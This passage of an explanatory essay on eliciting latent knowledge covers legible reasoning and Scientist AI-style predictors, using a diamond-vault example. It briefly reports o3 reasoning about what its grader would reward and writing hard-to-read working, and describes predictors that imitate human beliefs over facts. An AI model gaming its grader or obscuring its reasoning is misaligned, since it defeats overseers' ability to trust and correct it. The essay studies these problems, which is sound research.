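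But text is evidence of what people believe. A network that predicts text well has to model when people will say that a diamond is present, which is what the human simulator does. Also, not every planner learns from text. Meta's robot planner learned from video and records of an arm's movements, and the vault's predictor might do the same.

Further training can also pull a model away from ordinary language. Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and reinforcement learning rewards working that leads to good answers, whether or not anyone can read it. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported in 2025 that R1-Zero, a model trained to reason by reinforcement learning alone, tended to mix languages in its working. For the next model, R1, the company added a reward for keeping to one language, which made the working easier to read but slightly reduced performance.

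Reasoning that mixes two languages is a mild problem, since someone who knew both could still follow it. Apollo Research and OpenAI published stranger examples the same year. OpenAI's o3 used ordinary words such as "watchers" and "disclaim" in ways that were hard to interpret, but other passages were so clear that researchers could see it working out what its grader would reward. So reinforcement learning can make a model's reasoning harder to read while leaving some of it clear.

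These examples concern how a model writes, and a model could write strangely about familiar things. It could also write fluent English while relying mostly on an unfamiliar calculation inside the network, just as AlphaZero's surprising plan consists of moves that any beginner can read. Training on language makes it much more likely that a model has the concept of a diamond, but not that it uses that concept when predicting what a plan will do.

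### Models built with stated meanings

Developers could decide in advance what some of a network's variables mean, instead of hoping that it will learn human concepts. The orbit study by Vafa and colleagues suggests that this can help. Their oracle found the right law in every sample because it received the right quantities from the start. They also cite Lemos and colleagues (2023), who recovered Newton's law from a network trained on orbits after changing its architecture.

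Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has proposed a system called Scientist AI that would apply the idea much more widely. It would estimate how likely statements are to be true, and would have no goals of its own. Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop it.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) describes a design that tries to keep truth separate from what people say. Because much of the text on the internet is false, the system trains on "the guard wrote that the diamond is in the vault", which is true even if the guard was wrong, instead of treating "the diamond is in the vault" as a fact. The design requires "the diamond is in the vault" to be one of the latent variables that could explain why the guard wrote this. A second component, the Explainer, can add other explanations, which here might include a fake or a bribe.

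In an example with invented numbers, three guards look at the pedestal, and each correctly reports what it seems to hold 90% of the time. Under an ordinary plan, there is an 89% chance that the diamond is there, a 10% chance that the pedestal is visibly empty, and a 1% chance that it holds a perfect fake. If all three guards report a diamond, Bayes' rule raises the probability that the diamond is there to about 99%.

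Now suppose the plan probably puts a fake on the pedestal, so that the starting chances are 9%, 1% and 90%. Three reports of a diamond then leave only a 9% probability that the real diamond is there. The system would predict reassuring reports but still give "the diamond is in the vault" a low probability, which is what the owner needs to know.

The paper argues that its training method favours factual explanations over imitating what people say, because one fact can explain what many sources wrote. It also gives conditions under which the system's probabilities approach the correct Bayesian ones.

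Requiring the variable to exist deals with one problem in imitative generalization, where the search had no reason to link the model's terms to human ones. But training might still attach the label "the diamond is there" to what people believe, which predicts their reports better than the facts do if they all make the same mistake about fakes. The paper relies on explicit assumptions to favour the factual explanation, and these are most doubtful when a plan fools everyone in the same way. It would help to have evidence that depends on where the diamond is rather than on what the guards think, such as the same diamond turning up at a dealer's shop.

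The loss in performance is hard to estimate. If every latent variable has to be a statement that people can read, the system has the same problems as the reference manual written in text, and may have no good way to store the look of a certain curve or a feel for chess positions. If the system can also use unnamed variables, it may predict better, but a dangerous plan might depend on them. Lomasov and colleagues suggest a similar compromise for chess, either training that preserves human concepts or a system that separates strategy from tactics.

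How much a model loses by being made to use human concepts probably depends on how good those concepts are. People already know the right quantities for describing planets, and a model that is given them learns more than one that isn't. But a chess program that had to justify each move by textbook principles would be unlikely to consider giving up its queen for a bishop and a knight.
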